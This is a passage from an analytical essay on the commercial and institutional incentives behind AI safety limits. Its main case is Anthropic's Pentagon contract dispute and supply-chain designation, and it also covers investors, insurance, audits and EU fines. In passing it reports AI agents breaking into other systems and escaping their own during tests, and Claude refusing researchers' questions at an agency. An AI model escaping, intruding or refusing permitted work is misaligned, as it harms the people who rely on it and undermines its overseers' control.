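Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States.

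According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government acted against Anthropic on 27 February and 3 March, after negotiations failed. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had received the supply chain risk designation before.

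The contract was small for Anthropic, whose annualised revenue, according to a source quoted by Reuters, passed $65 billion by the end of July. The ban on contractors threatened far more of its business, since many large companies do some defence work. In March, a California judge temporarily blocked the ban. Semafor reports that this eased fears that Anthropic would lose customers well beyond the military.

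The government made the designations under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August, a California court ruled the first designation unlawful. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. That designation bars Claude from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department, a narrower ban than the government first announced.

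The department's case was about reliability. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The appeals court found this concern reasonable and held that the law doesn't require the supplier to have bad intentions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its government model after delivery.

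This is the restriction claim in a military setting, and it has some merit. A soldier who depends on a system may be harmed if it refuses at the wrong moment, and the people Anthropic's limits would protect, such as citizens under surveillance, are not the buyer. But unreliability would justify buying a different model, not barring contractors from using Claude for unrelated civilian work, which the government originally demanded.

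The dispute is therefore strong evidence that an institution can penalise the developer of a constrained design by more than the value of the purchases the institution withdraws. It is weaker evidence that the constraint alone caused the penalty, because if the California court is right about retaliation, a company that had quietly kept the same limits might have lost only the contract.

Seventeen former national security officials warned in October that the Anthropic ruling could discourage developers from limiting how customers use their technology, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Their prediction is plausible, but a developer that drops a limit for this reason is unlikely to announce it. Anthropic asked the court to reconsider (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).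 On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing by the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

The argument Anthropic used for dropping its promise to pause does not easily explain its refusal. If another company will supply the department anyway, refusing prevents very little. Anthropic may consider some uses wrong whatever its competitors do, or it may have wanted to keep the trust of its employees and other customers. The expected losses also differed. Refusing risked a $200 million contract and an unprecedented penalty that Anthropic might not have foreseen, while keeping the promise to pause could have stopped its development for years.

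### What institutions add to the payoff

The Defense Department changed Anthropic's payoff as a buyer. Investors, insurers and regulators can also make a safer design more or less profitable.

Investors have the most money at stake. Anthropic has raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and has confidentially filed draft paperwork to sell shares to the public in the US. A 1% fall in that valuation would be $9.65 billion, 48 times the value of the defence contract. If investors expect fast growth, a long pause could cost the owners far more than losing any customer. A serious accident could do the same, so investors also have a reason to want safeguards against accidents that people would trace to the company.

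Selling shares to the public would probably make Anthropic more careful about what it promises, because investors can sue a company that misleads them. The risk of lawsuits encourages promises the company can keep, but also vague ones. Ownership also affects the incentive to race. A pension fund with shares in every leading developer has less reason to want a race than a founder who owns part of only one, because the fund gains little when one developer overtakes another.

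Procurement can affect products that the buyer never uses. Suppose a contractor gets a fifth of its revenue from the Defense Department. It could use a different model for the department and Claude for its other work, but it would have to pay for two systems and make sure that nobody used the wrong one, so it may drop Claude entirely. The same mechanism could favour safety if a large buyer required, say, human approval for every payment to a new recipient, and suppliers found it cheaper to build one version for everyone.

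Insurance can weaken the effect of liability even for harms that people can trace, such as the break-ins. In a hypothetical case, a company faces a 2% yearly chance of a $500 million claim, and a safer design would halve that chance.

| | Ordinary design | Safer design |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims each year | $10 million | $5 million |
| Premium if the insurer can check the design | $10 million | $5 million |
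| Premium if the insurer cannot check | $10 million | $10 million |

If the insurer can check whether a design is safer, the company will pay up to $5 million a year for the safer design. Otherwise, the company saves nothing by being safer, because the insurer pays the claims either way. Reliable audits would therefore make insurance a better incentive for safety, but they would help less with catastrophes, since no insurer could pay for one.

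On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. It has no legal force, and in Gan's model it would do little to slow a race. But a company that signs, rejects its auditor's advice and then has an accident may find it harder to claim that nobody warned it. The signing came four days after the appeals court upheld the penalty against Anthropic, so the government was asking for safety controls in general while punishing a supplier for two specific limits.

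When a law requires audits, as Illinois's audit law does, no developer it covers can get ahead by skipping them. But if the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, and a state may find it hard to enforce strict rules against companies that could move elsewhere.

The EU relies more on fines. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. A 10% chance of that fine would justify spending up to €150 million to avoid it. That would cover tests, reports and filters, but probably not a pause that could cost billions.

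Anthropic notes that California, New York and the EU have started to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. If regulators can punish a company for breaking its plan, the company has a reason to promise less. Anthropic keeps its legal compliance plans in a separate document, which leaves it freer to set ambitious goals in its voluntary policy.

### Does restraint need an incident?

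This record could mean that companies limit their products only after an incident or under outside pressure, or that they also do so for their own commercial or ethical reasons. The table compares the main cases in which companies added or kept a limit.

| Decision | What came before it | Possible benefit to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, 2025 | Tests that could not rule out dangerous help | Lower risk of a scandal or lawsuit |
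| OpenAI's training pauses | A break-in and an attempted escape | Repaired systems and fewer claims from victims |
| Anthropic's pause of higher-risk training | Break-ins during tests | Much the same |
| Limits on Astra's cyber functions | Capability tests, and the July break-in | Lower liability, and sales to approved users |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests, after both OpenAI incidents | Avoids selling an unreliable product |
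| Anthropic's limits on military use | Outside pressure to remove them | Trust of employees and other customers |

Companies have sometimes kept safety limits under pressure and added new ones as a precaution. Anthropic kept its limits on military use despite pressure to drop them, and it added its ASL-3 safeguards after tests, without any known attack. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

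Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something like its policy, because the work needed help from many teams with other priorities. A voluntary rule can therefore change what a company builds, at least when the burden is moderate.

But incidents seem to matter when restraint is more expensive. In these cases, companies interrupted training only after their agents had broken into other systems or escaped from their own. The limits they set without an incident were mostly narrower, affecting certain requests or uses. GPT-6.1 Astra may be an exception, but OpenAI shelved it about a week after the September incident, when the company was under scrutiny and more than a thousand AI company employees had signed the letter about pacing development. Outsiders can't tell whether the same test results would have stopped the release a year earlier.

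The record is also incomplete, and its gaps could mislead in either direction. Companies usually announce a pause that follows a public incident, because people are asking what they will do. They have less reason to disclose a product they decided not to build, which would support the second reading, or a warning they ignored without consequences, which would support the first. A better test would be a case where a company withheld a product that worked well, was legal and was already profitable for competitors. Anthropic's position on military use is the closest example.

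Revenue grew throughout this period. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion in late September, compared with a little over $20 billion for 2025. This suggests that the limits did not ruin the companies that set them, but they may still have reduced revenue. If a company's revenue doubles from $20 billion to $40 billion with a limit in place but would have reached $44 billion without it, the limit cost the company $4 billion in revenue.

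Revenue is also a poor measure of a training pause's effect, because a pause delays future models while customers keep paying for existing ones. Any loss would show up later. The $65 billion figure for Anthropic is for the end of July, before it announced its own pause. Growth may even have made restraint possible, because a company with fast-rising sales can afford an 11-day interruption more easily than one that is running out of money.
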